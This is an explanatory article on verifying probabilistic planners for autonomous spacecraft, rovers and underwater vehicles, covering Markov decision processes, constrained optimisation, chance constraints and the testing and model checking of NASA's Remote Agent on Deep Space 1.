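# Verifying planners that maximise expected mission reward under safety constraints

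## What these planners do and what it means to verify them

A model-based planner is a program that chooses a vehicle's actions using a model, which predicts how each available action will affect the vehicle and its surroundings, often with probabilities. Engineers have built such planners since the 1990s for spacecraft, planetary rovers and underwater vehicles, which spend long stretches out of reach of a human operator. The usual aim is to maximise expected mission reward, which is the average value that people assign to what the mission achieves, taken over all the outcomes the model predicts are possible.

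These planners maximise expected mission reward subject to constraints. A resource constraint limits something the mission uses up, such as energy, time or data storage. A safety constraint is a requirement on behaviour that the planner may not violate to gain reward. Verifying a planner means showing that it meets its specification, which states precisely what the planner or the vehicle must and must not do.

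### From a mission to a Markov decision process

Scientists want to explore craters at the lunar south pole for water, but some of these craters never get sunlight, so a solar-powered rover cannot recharge inside them. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) treats this as a planning problem. The rover has a list of waypoints to visit in order. Its state, meaning everything about the present that the planner needs to predict what comes next, consists of the map cell, the time, the battery charge and the number of the next waypoint. Its actions are to drive to a neighbouring cell, to wait, or to do the science at a waypoint. Each completed piece of science earns one point and every other action carries a tiny penalty, so the expected reward is roughly the expected number of waypoints visited.

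Faults stop the rover at random as it drives, at a known average rate, and each causes a fixed delay. At an average of one fault every five kilometres, the chance of driving one kilometre without a fault is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. A fault in sunlight may do no harm, while the same fault in shadow may make the rover miss its last chance to charge. The mission must end in a "safe haven", a place where the rover can hibernate and reach a set charge by a set time. A long enough run of faults will drain any battery, so no plan can guarantee that the rover reaches one. Lamarre and colleagues instead cap the probability of failure, using what is called a chance constraint.

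*Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (Rossi, Branch and colleagues, 2024) instead treats danger as a penalty in the reward. Its vehicle, IceNode, drifts under Antarctic ice shelves and steers only by changing depth to catch a different current. A numerical ocean model supplies the probability of each current at each place. Reaching the zone where the ice meets the bedrock earns a reward, energy use lowers the total, and drifting out of navigable water ends the run with a negative reward. That negative reward is not strictly a safety constraint, because a large enough positive reward can outweigh it.

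The standard mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It is a tuple (S, A, P, R, s₀), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) the reward for taking action a in state s, and s₀ the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters, such as the energy already spent, therefore has to appear in the state. (IceNode knows its position only roughly, which makes its problem a partially observable MDP.)

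A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its expected total reward over n decisions is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) ], where aₜ = π(sₜ)

and E denotes the average over all the sequences of states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities under P.

A planner that optimises only the average can pass over a plan that is almost as good on average and much more consistent. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of five plans for an underwater vehicle inspecting tanks on the seabed. The shortest plan, which a typical planner would select, took 293 seconds on average with a variance of 1.92. Another took 294 seconds with a variance of 0.02. If those variances are in seconds squared, the standard deviations were about 1.4 and 0.14 seconds, so the stakes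 in this scene were small.

### The Bellman equation, worked by hand

Comparing all policies one by one soon becomes hopeless: ten states with two actions each already allow 1,024 of them. The Bellman equation, which dates from the 1950s, avoids the comparison by working backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the most expected reward obtainable from state s with k decisions left. Then

Vₖ(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) }, with V₀(s) = 0

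where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the best available combination of reward now and average value later. For missions without a fixed end, planners usually multiply the later value by a discount factor slightly below 1, as Rossi and colleagues do.

In an invented example, a rover makes two decisions. It first chooses whether to cross a shadowed hollow or go round it in sunlight. Crossing earns 4 points but leaves the battery low with probability 0.2 and high otherwise. Going round earns 2 points and always leaves the battery high. The rover then chooses whether to drill, for 10 points, or retreat, for 2. Drilling on a high battery is harmless, but drilling on a low battery strands the rover with probability 0.3, and the engineers count a stranded rover as minus 50.

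The last decision comes first:

- High battery: drilling gives 10 and retreating gives 2, so V₁(high) = 10.
- Low battery: drilling gives 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 and retreating gives 2, so V₁(low) = 2.

These values then go into the first decision:

- Cross the hollow: 4 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4.
- Go round: 2 + 10 = 12.

The best policy is to cross the hollow, then drill if the battery is high and retreat if it is low. A plan, by contrast, is a fixed sequence or schedule of actions. Crossing and then drilling whatever the battery level is worth only 4 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 11, so the best fixed plan is to go round and drill, for 12. The policy earns 0.4 more because it can retreat when the battery is low, which makes crossing better than going round.

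### Planning once, or planning again

A team can do all the planning computation before the mission. Rossi and colleagues do this for IceNode, a vehicle that has no contact once it is under the ice. It carries a stored table of state values, and looking up the next depth takes very little computing. Planning once is also common when the plan is a plain schedule. *Marine Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Scheduling to Maximise Scientific Impact* (2026) holds the weather, the science requirements and the cost of each route fixed from the time the plan is made, and leaves replanning for later work.

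Replanning means running the planner again during the mission when events depart from the prediction. Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, a NASA paper that first appeared in 2002, cite an estimate that failed plans left the 1997 Mars Pathfinder rover idle for 40% to 75% of its time. This is a reason to replan, but they doubt that replanning alone is enough, because flight computers are slow, ground staff must approve risky actions and usually send commands only once a day, and some remedies need preparation, such as warming up a backup system. Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues add that by the time a robot replans, it has already committed to a plan that may be unreliable.

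A plan with a few branches lies between a fixed sequence of actions and a full policy. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) looks for the best plan with at most k branches; if k is unlimited, the result is the optimal policy. Keeping k small is useful largely because it makes the plan easier to check. Each rover plan has to pass detailed simulations of light, energy, heat and terrain, and Bresina and colleagues point out that the operators must also be able to understand it. Requiring a checkable plan can therefore reduce expected reward before any checking begins.

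Caution can also reduce expected reward. In a small rover problem from Bresina and colleagues, with a start time of 13:45, planning for the worst case produces a safe plan worth 10 points whatever happens. The more ambitious plan is worth 0 points in the worst case, 100 in the best and 32 on average.

### What there is to check

"The planner has been verified" can mean at least seven different things.

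| What people check | What success establishes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every plan the model allows obeys the stated rules | That the world behaves like the model |
| The specification | The rules are precise and do not conflict | That they are the right rules and none is missing |
| The planning algorithm | For any valid model, its answers obey the constraints, or are optimal | That the code follows the algorithm, and that the model is true |
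| The code | The program computes what the algorithm prescribes | That the algorithm and the model suit the mission |
| A single plan | This sequence obeys the rules if events go as predicted | Anything about the next plan, or about surprises |
| A whole policy | The rules hold, or fail with a known probability, in every situation the model contains | That the probabilities are right and no situation is missing |
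| The vehicle carrying out the plan | The complete system behaved acceptably in the conditions tried | Its behaviour in other conditions |

Several of these results have to be combined to show much about a planner. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain that plans from the planner flown on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe must be correct if the requirements follow logically from the model and the planner never breaks the model's rules. They add that someone must still establish that the requirements themselves are complete and correct. A planner can also fail by producing no plan before its time runs out.

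A planning engine stays largely the same from one application to the next, while each application needs a new model. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) reported in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors turn up in the models.

Checking a model can produce false alarms. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, discuss a case in which engineers searched a model for any schedule with fewer than five data-producing activities. The search found a schedule that used both opportunities to empty the data buffer while the buffer was still empty, then filled all four places and had no room for the fifth block. Shrinah and Eder object that no sound planner would return this schedule, because its goal was to schedule five such activities. Repairing the "error" might even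 damage a good model. They propose searching only for action sequences that break the rule and also reach the goal. The result is narrower, because it holds for only one goal and one starting state at a time.

Other teams check the planner's output rather than the planner itself. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (2020) describes a separate program on board a satellite that accepts or rejects each new sequence of commands. The checker can be much simpler than the planner, but it checks each sequence against a description of the satellite, so it won't detect an error in that description.

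A proof about an autonomous system may not cover the quality of its plans. One property proved in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) is that if a satellite's reasoning program requests a plan to reach a position, it eventually believes that it has received one. This property is useful, but the proof uses a placeholder where the plan would be, so it does not show whether the plan is any good.

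The usual evidence for a whole policy is simulation or calculation inside a model. Rossi and colleagues ran 500 simulated drifts for each way of steering IceNode. Their policy brought 88.8% of the vehicles to the target zone within three months, against 66.6% for the rule used by an earlier float campaign and 33.8% for vehicles that simply drifted. But the simulated currents came from the same ocean model that had supplied the policy's probabilities, though with more of its short-term variation left in, so the results are evidence of the policy's quality but hardly any evidence of the ocean model's. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, make the general point that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

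They also describe how parts that each work as designed can together make a vehicle unsafe. A self-driving car had a path planner, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that turned the wheels more slowly at low speed to protect the mechanism. On a sharp turn into traffic, the slow steering made the car run wide towards a concrete barrier. The safety system then braked, which slowed the steering further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction.

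### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment.

For the lunar rover, verification would show that the policy keeps the probability of failure under the cap, given the assumed fault rate. Validation would check whether this rover really has one fault every five kilometres on this soil, and whether the scientists care about the number of waypoints. These validation questions have no purely mathematical answer. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a set of space-mission planning tasks with automatic checkers, notes that a plan can pass a check of its form and still observe no valuable target.

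### Why a planner is harder to verify than a list of commands

With a traditional command sequence, engineers specify what the spacecraft will do, and they can read, simulate and debate the sequence before sending it. With a planner, they specify a model and some goals, and the planner computes the behaviour, which may happen far from Earth. Smith and colleagues faced billions of possible inputs and outputs. A test covers one input and its output, and it supports a conclusion about other inputs only if similar inputs lead to similar plans.

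Small changes in a planner's inputs often change its plan. In the two-step example, crossing the hollow has an expected reward of 14 − 8p, where p is the probability of a low battery, and going round has a reward of 12. The two are equal at p = 0.25. If the estimate of p rises from 0.24 to 0.26, the rover goes round instead of crossing, although the expected reward barely changes. Real planners have many such thresholds. In the problem of Bresina and colleagues, if the rover starts between 13:40 and about 13:48, it is best to abandon the main target at once and look for other rocks. If it starts before or after that window, it is better to postpone the decision. For the Deep Space 1 planner, Smith and colleagues identified by hand 25 start times at which the structure of the plan changed. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those times, which exposed two new bugs. Their analysis also showed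 that the planner would find no plan for 0.5% of possible start times.

Optimisation adds another difficulty, because an optimiser tends to use all the risk it is allowed when higher rewards come with more danger. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), a simulated Mars rover must find the shortest route that keeps its probability of failure within a limit, and shorter routes pass more rocks. The best route's probability of failure will tend to be close to that limit, since accepting more risk could allow a shorter route.

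The invented rover shows the same pressure. If the penalty of 50 is replaced by a 6% cap on the probability of stranding, the best policy crosses the hollow and drills whatever the battery reads, for an expected 14 points and a risk of exactly 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the cap is lowered to 5% and the policy can make random choices, it drills on a low battery five times out of six, which again uses the whole allowance. A cautious human driver would probably leave some margin, but this policy leaves none. If the true chance of stranding on a low battery is 0.36 rather than 0.3, the mission runs a 6% risk under a 5% cap, and every calculation within the model will still show that the cap is met.

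## The first planners in space and the errors testing missed, 1996–2004

In May 1999 NASA put a spacecraft under the command of an onboard planner for the first time. The planner, Remote Agent, ran on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies. One motive was the cost of ground crews. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, put these crews at 100 to 300 people for the whole life of a traditional planetary mission.

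This planner searched for a schedule that satisfied every constraint in its model, rather than one that maximised expected reward, and it could drop low-priority goals that did not fit. The people checking it therefore wanted to know whether its schedules obeyed the rules and whether it produced them in time.

### How Remote Agent turned goals into commands

Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned goals from the ground, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke each task into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software and checked that they took effect. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with those its hardware model predicted, inferred which component had most probably failed and proposed a repair. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft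 on standby and requested a new plan.

The planner's model was declarative, meaning that it stated which activities and conditions had to accompany one another. A general-purpose search program then found a schedule. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reproduces the rule for the ion engine. The engine must be in standby immediately before and after each period of thrusting. The spacecraft must point in one direction throughout that period, and thrusting uses 2,416 watts. Another rule requires a turn before and after each period of constant pointing.

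To build a schedule, the planner started from a goal, looked up and added the activities that goal required, and then did the same for each of those activities. For example, determining the probe's position required pictures of asteroids. To take them, the camera had to point at each asteroid, which required a turn, and the planner got the turn's duration from the attitude control software. When a choice led to a conflict, the planner went back and tried another. The finished plans were small, with 15 to 25 activities to execute and 90 to 134 constraints, but the flight computer needed 50 to 90 minutes to produce one.

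Engineers could read and edit these rules without changing the search program. But Bernard and colleagues found that small changes took a lot of work to check, because different parts of the model could rest on different unstated assumptions and interact unexpectedly.

### Testing the planner on the ground

Smith and colleagues could run just under 300 planner tests in each six-week cycle. They described an input by 20 parameters, such as the start time, the health of the camera and the duration of a turn, and chose a few values of each, largely by intuition. They built two sets of tests. The "all-values" set changed one parameter at a time from a baseline known to work, so the cause of any failure was obvious. The "all-pairs" set included every pair of parameter values in at least one test. The size of this set grows in proportion to (v/2) · log₂ k, where k is the number of parameters and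 v the number of values each can take, so a few hundred tests can cover 80 parameters or more.

A program then checked every plan. Comparing plans only with the planner's own model would not have exposed a mistake in the model, so the team wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in first-order logic and had spacecraft engineers review English versions. The program also translated the model's rules into the same logic, typically in the form "if the plan contains activity A, it also contains an activity B that stands in relation R to A in time". Checking plans against these translated rules could show that the search program had broken a rule of the model. Both checks could still miss an error in the requirements or in their translation into English.

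Smith and colleagues sorted the defects by the way they came to light:

| Kind of defect | Found by the all-values and all-pairs tests | Found by interface tests or by chance during development |
|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 28 | 24 |
| Search program | 27 | 30 |

The two sets caught 88% of the known defects in the first two rows and about half of those in the last two. These percentages somewhat overstate the tests' success, because they leave out defects that no one found. Changing one value at a time exposed 104 of the 129 defects in the middle column, and testing pairs added only 25. Pairwise tests cannot reliably find bugs that depend on three quantities at once. The team found one such bug by luck, and it depended on the engine's start-up time, the time to the next navigation window and the length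 of the turn to the first asteroid.

Manual work was the bottleneck in testing. Running the tests and the checker took about half a working day per cycle, while updating and debugging the test cases took three weeks and reviewing the results took another week and a half.

The most serious trouble came from a late change to the mission. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project imposed new limits on the experiment, and the team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the shorter schedule left no slack between activities, so the planner had to undo and redo its choices far more often and could run out of time without finding a plan. The team had also designed its tests for turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. It had no time to rebuild the whole test suite, so it designed the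 two-day scenario to avoid the troublesome combinations and added the 88 start-time tests already described.

By then even a correct fix was risky, because it changed software that had already passed its tests. A review board rejected 18 of the 66 changes submitted to it from January 1999 on. The team often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not matter. The drawback of verification by testing is that a mission does less than it could when there is no time to retest.

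### Translating the executive for a model checker

The executive ran many tasks at once, and errors in such software can depend on the exact order in which the tasks' steps execute. A test covers only the order that happens to occur, while a model checker explores every order its model allows and reports the steps that led to any violation it finds.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they applied the model checker SPIN in April and May 1997 to the part of the executive that kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on, for instance, had to lock that property in a table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background process, the daemon, woke whenever the table or the record of the spacecraft's condition changed, and compared the two. If a locked property had failed,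 the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

SPIN could not read Lisp, the language the executive was written in, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines by hand as a 500-line model in SPIN's own language. The model left out most details that did not concern the table and allowed only a few tasks and properties. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about another week. A typical run covered 3,000 to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

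The group checked two requirements. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second was that if a locked property fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the second reads

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

SPIN exposed five errors. One violated the first requirement and three violated the second. These four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interleave in an unlucky order. (The fifth made some code run twice, which was wasteful but harmless.) The developers thought that they would probably not have found the errors otherwise. One of them turned out to matter a great deal later:

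1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter of events, finds that nothing new has happened, and is about to go to sleep.
3. Before it does, a property fails. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon goes to sleep and misses the failure.

The group proposed putting steps 2 and 4 inside a "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

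All the errors in the model were also errors in the Lisp program. But nobody had proved that the simplified model preserved every error in the original, so even if SPIN had found no errors, that would not have shown that the Lisp program was correct.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Its planner soon alarmed the team by searching differently than it had in the ground rehearsal. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets turned out to differ from the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it produced a correct plan.

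Around seven the next morning the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop. Two of the executive's threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were in deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same gap between checking a counter and going to sleep that SPIN had exposed in the daemon two years earlier, but in a different part of the code. Programmers had written that part after the first verification ended. Havelund and colleagues had in any case been evaluating a method, and had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the whole executive.

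Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the team had completed some 3,000 runs on the ground before the flight without the bug ever appearing. Even if those runs were independent and typical of flight, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure probability above about 1 in 1,000 per run. They were probably not typical, because the order in which tasks run depends on the computer and on whatever else is running, and the testers had no control over that order.

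The team identified the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a repair, but the project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team designed a new six-hour scenario overnight and ran it on Friday with the bug still in the software, judging that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. The scenario completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. During the run, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of that state was wrong. The error did no harm, but a plan based on a wrong estimate can fail even if the planner works correctly.

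Meanwhile a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tested whether formal methods could have found the deadlock. On the Friday afternoon some of its members began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they passed to colleagues without saying where they thought the error was. By Sunday morning this second team had written a small model in Java, translated it automatically for SPIN with Java PathFinder, and found the deadlock. The trial was not blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The result is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the error without knowing it existed.

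The software that executed the plans failed, but the plans were sound. Smith and colleagues report that the onboard planner showed no faults during the experiment. Even a correct proof that every plan obeyed the spacecraft's rules would not have prevented the deadlock, because the executive stopped carrying out a good plan. The work with SPIN also did not address whether the planner's schedules were safe or worth following. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the team had concentrated its tests on the models and had tested the reusable programs underneath them mainly as a side effect. They recommended formal methods for those programs, whose cost several missions could share.

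### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, describes how they prepared a planner for NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite before the software took control in flight. The planner was meant to let the satellite spot events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and plan new observations of them without waiting for the ground. Because the satellite was already in orbit, the engineers had a record of real operations to compare the planner with.

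The design placed two layers of software between the planner and the hardware. The planner, CASPER, scheduled activities over tens of minutes. An executive called SCL turned them into commands and checked each against its own rules over a few seconds. The satellite's original flight software then rejected any command it recognised as dangerous, whatever the source. For example, it would abort a manoeuvre that pointed the instruments at the sun. Chien and colleagues did not consider the flight software foolproof, so they wanted CASPER and SCL never to depend on it.

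The engineers built the planner's model from operations documents, then had the planner produce command sequences for science requests that the satellite had already carried out. A difference between these sequences and the ones the operators had sent could mean the model was missing a constraint. The engineers also compared the predicted readings with the satellite's recorded telemetry. Deep Space 1's developers built their models before launch, so they had no such record. These comparisons are validation rather than verification, and they cover only the operations on record.

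Specialists in each subsystem also listed ways the software might harm the satellite, and the team added every safeguard that took reasonable effort. One hazard was overheating, so Hyperion, an imaging instrument, could not stay on for longer than 19 minutes. The planner had to follow each command to switch an instrument on with a timely command to switch it off. SCL separately timed the instrument and switched it off if the planner's command did not come.

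A program generated some of SCL's checks by translating constraints in the planner's model into code. This saves work and avoids copying errors, but the checks are no longer independent of the model, so an error in the model passes into the check that should catch it. An example in the paper by Chien and colleagues happens to illustrate the risk. They write that Hyperion's cover must be open for calibration, but the planner's model requires the cover's status to be "closed", and so does the check generated from it. This may be only a slip in the paper or an oddity in how the status is named. Either way, comparing the model with the check would not reveal a mistake, because the two agree.

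The test plan called for simulations that each covered seven days of operations, with several windows in which the planner could schedule observations. The engineers varied the science goals and the satellite's initial condition, and the simulator also changed that condition during a run. SCL checked the planner's output, and the simulator checked SCL's commands. The flight software had a separate, more conventional test plan.

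### Searching the planning model for unsafe plans

On both spacecraft, engineers looked for mistakes in the planning model mainly by examining the plans generated from it. A model checker can instead search the model directly for any sequence of actions that breaks a rule. However, this search can raise false alarms, as in the data buffer example described earlier, where it returned a sequence that no planner pursuing its goal would choose.

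Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to limit the search to sequences that also reach the goal. They demonstrate it on a standard cave-diving puzzle. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks, and each swim or photograph uses one. Under the safety rule, the diver must never be in the cave beyond the entrance without a full tank at hand. The goal is to photograph the first chamber and return to the surface.

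An ordinary search immediately finds a violation in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water, swims to the chamber and has no air left to return. This is another false alarm because the sequence does not reach the goal.

To build the goal into the search, Shrinah and Eder change the property that the model checker tests. If p is the safety rule, g the goal and F means "at some point", the new property is

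¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

and any violation of it both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. One more change is necessary. Without it, SPIN returned a sequence in which the diver completes the mission safely, goes back into the water and then runs out of air. A planner stops once it has reached its goal, so Shrinah and Eder block every action after that point. With both changes SPIN searched exhaustively and found no violation, which means that the model is safe for this goal and this starting state.

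The result depends heavily on the wording of the goal. When Shrinah and Eder asked only for the photograph and left out the return to the surface, SPIN found a plan that takes the picture and leaves the diver without air. A planner given that goal could choose this plan. The model's safety depends partly on how the goals are written, and checking the model alone will not reveal a badly written goal.

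The guarantee also assumes a planner that never adds needless detours, since a detour could break the rule on the way to the goal. And it assumes a faithful translation of the planning model into SPIN's language, which Shrinah and Eder did not verify. The answer is a plain yes or no. (Probabilistic model checking, a later development in this story, also computes how likely a violation is.)

An unrestricted search raises false alarms, but if it finds no violation, the result holds for every goal from the given starting state. This matters when goals change late. The Deep Space 1 team had to rewrite its scenario about two months before the flight, and in the two-day version the planner might have had to restart at any of 172,800 seconds. A check tied to one goal and one starting state would have had to be repeated for each of these times, unless someone could show that many of them were equivalent.

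## Putting a limit on risk into the optimisation, 1999–2016

Nobody can predict how far a Mars rover's wheels will slip or how much energy a drive will use. In 2002 Bresina and colleagues posed this problem as a challenge to planning researchers because existing methods did not fit it. Those methods mostly treated actions as instantaneous and allowed only one at a time, but a rover's activities overlap and differ in length. They also gave each action a short list of possible outcomes, although time and energy vary continuously. They could solve only small problems, while a rover's daily plan contains about a hundred actions.

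In the paper's small example, a rover approaches a target, digs, backs away and takes spectral images, with two less valuable alternatives if time or energy runs short. Bresina and colleagues found the best policy by working backwards through a grid of 420 times and 200 energy levels. The eight activities produced about 2.7 million states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of activities. The method also assumes that energy only goes down, so it fails for a rover that recharges in sunlight.

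*A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014) addresses the challenge with an MDP that treats time and energy as continuous. Its planner also chooses which goals to pursue when the rover cannot achieve them all.

Managing energy well does not necessarily limit danger, however. In the 2002 example, the only consequence of running out of energy during an activity is that the activity earns nothing. If a flat battery could end the mission, the planner would need some way to weigh that possibility against the reward.

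### Rewards and costs in one linear programme

A constrained MDP gives each action a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and requires the expected total cost to stay within a limit C. The cost can be energy, or it can be 1 for losing the vehicle and 0 for everything else, in which case the expected total cost is the probability of loss. Rules about the order of events need something richer, such as temporal logic. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard account of the theory.

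The usual method of solution doesn't look for the best action state by state. It looks for x(s, a), the number of times the vehicle will take action a in state s, on average, over the whole mission. The planner solves

maximise Σ R(s, a) · x(s, a)

under three conditions:

- Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ C, which keeps the expected cost within the limit.
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a) for every state s′ in which the mission is still running. Here start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others.
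- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The middle condition requires the vehicle to act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. All the expressions are linear in x, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The solution gives a policy that, in state s, takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total of x for that state. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that, when the mission's score is an undiscounted total, the programme's best value equals that of the original problem and policies of this form are sufficient.

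These policies may have to choose actions at random. An MDP without constraints never needs this, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that one non-random policy can be best from every starting point. Without the cost limit, the possible values of x form a many-sided solid whose corners are the non-random policies, and a linear programme always has a best solution at a corner. The cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners on edges between two of the old ones, so each new corner is a mixture of two policies. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with M constraints has a best policy that uses at most M more actions than a non-random one. With a single cost limit, that policy has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

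### Two routes and a cap of 1%

Suppose a team can send a rover to a crater by either of two routes. Route A has an expected reward of 60 and a 0.1% chance of losing the rover. Route B has an expected reward of 100 and a 3% chance. The team caps the chance of loss at 1%.

Let q be the probability of taking route B. The cap requires

0.001 · (1 − q) + 0.03 · q ≤ 0.01

which gives q ≤ 0.009 / 0.029, or about 0.31. The expected reward is 60 + 40q, so the best policy takes B with probability 0.31 and earns about 72.4. A policy that may not randomise has to take A, because B alone breaks the cap, and it earns 60.

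The policy meets the cap only on average over the coin toss. A rover sent down route B still runs a 3% risk, three times the cap. If the team sent 1,000 rovers, it would lose about nine of the roughly 310 that took route B, and probably at most one or two of the 690 on route A. A program that checks this policy will correctly compute a risk of 1%, even though neither route has that risk.

A team that repeats the same kind of trip can use a fixed rotation instead of choosing at random. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that a round-robin policy is optimal when the reward and the single constraint are both long-run averages. This result doesn't help a team that has one rover and will make only one trip.

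Many teams would rather not choose a spacecraft's actions at random. The best deterministic policy is easy to find when there are only two routes, but hard to find in general, because a cap on total risk links otherwise unrelated decisions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example with two choices in each of two states and a cap of 0.3 on the probability of reaching a bad state. Three of the four combinations respect the cap. The fourth has a probability of 0.36, although each of its choices respects the cap when paired with the other option in the other state, so a planner cannot decide what to do in each state separately.

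Finding the best policy under a risk limit resembles packing a bag under a weight limit. The best packing is easy to find if items can be cut into pieces, and the best policy is similarly easy to find if the policy can make random choices. With whole items, the packing problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* showed in 2000 that finding the best non-random policy is also NP-hard, because it includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

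Good approximations came much later. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the best deterministic policy as the user likes, which settles a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with constraints on parts of a process, finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard among policies that choose by the current state alone. This remains true if the policy may randomise and may break the constraints slightly.

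### A penalty or a limit

Moving from route A to route B adds 40 to the expected reward and 0.029 to the probability of loss. The exchange rate is 40 / 0.029, or about 1,379 units of reward per unit of loss probability. If the team raised its cap from 1% to 1.1%, the best expected reward would rise by about 1.4.

This exchange rate is also the penalty at which a planner switches routes. If the team drops the cap and instead subtracts a penalty λ for losing the rover, route A is worth 60 − 0.001λ and route B is worth 100 − 0.03λ. With a penalty of 1,000, these come to 59 and 70, so every rover takes B and runs a 3% risk. With a penalty of 2,000, they come to 58 and 40, so every rover takes A. The switch happens at 1,379, and no penalty makes a planner that doesn't randomise run a 1% risk.

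The advantages of a penalty are that the ordinary Bellman equation handles it, no coin is needed, and the planner applies the same valuation from the first decision to the last. But the risk then depends on the rewards. Suppose new images raise route B's reward to 200. A planner with a penalty of 2,000 switches to B, which is now worth 140 against 58, and the risk rises from 0.1% to 3% without anyone approving it. Under the cap, the risk would have stayed at 1%. That may not always be better, since the rover's owners might consider some discoveries worth a 3% risk.

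In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) write that the people responsible for most space missions want an explicit bound on the probability of failure, which a penalty does not provide. They report that before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere in 2004, ground operators decided whether to correct each rover's course by comparing its probability of landing safely with a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

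Operators also trade reward for safety without calculating a rate. Lamarre (2025) describes how, early in the Perseverance rover's mission, operators chose a long detour around a treacherous field of ripples over a shorter drive through it. They trusted the rover's self-driving software on the longer route because it had done well on similar ground, and they feared losing time to wheel trouble on the shorter one. Such a choice implies a rate at which they would give up reward for safety, though a single choice shows only that the rate was above or below some figure.

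### Adding up the risk of every step

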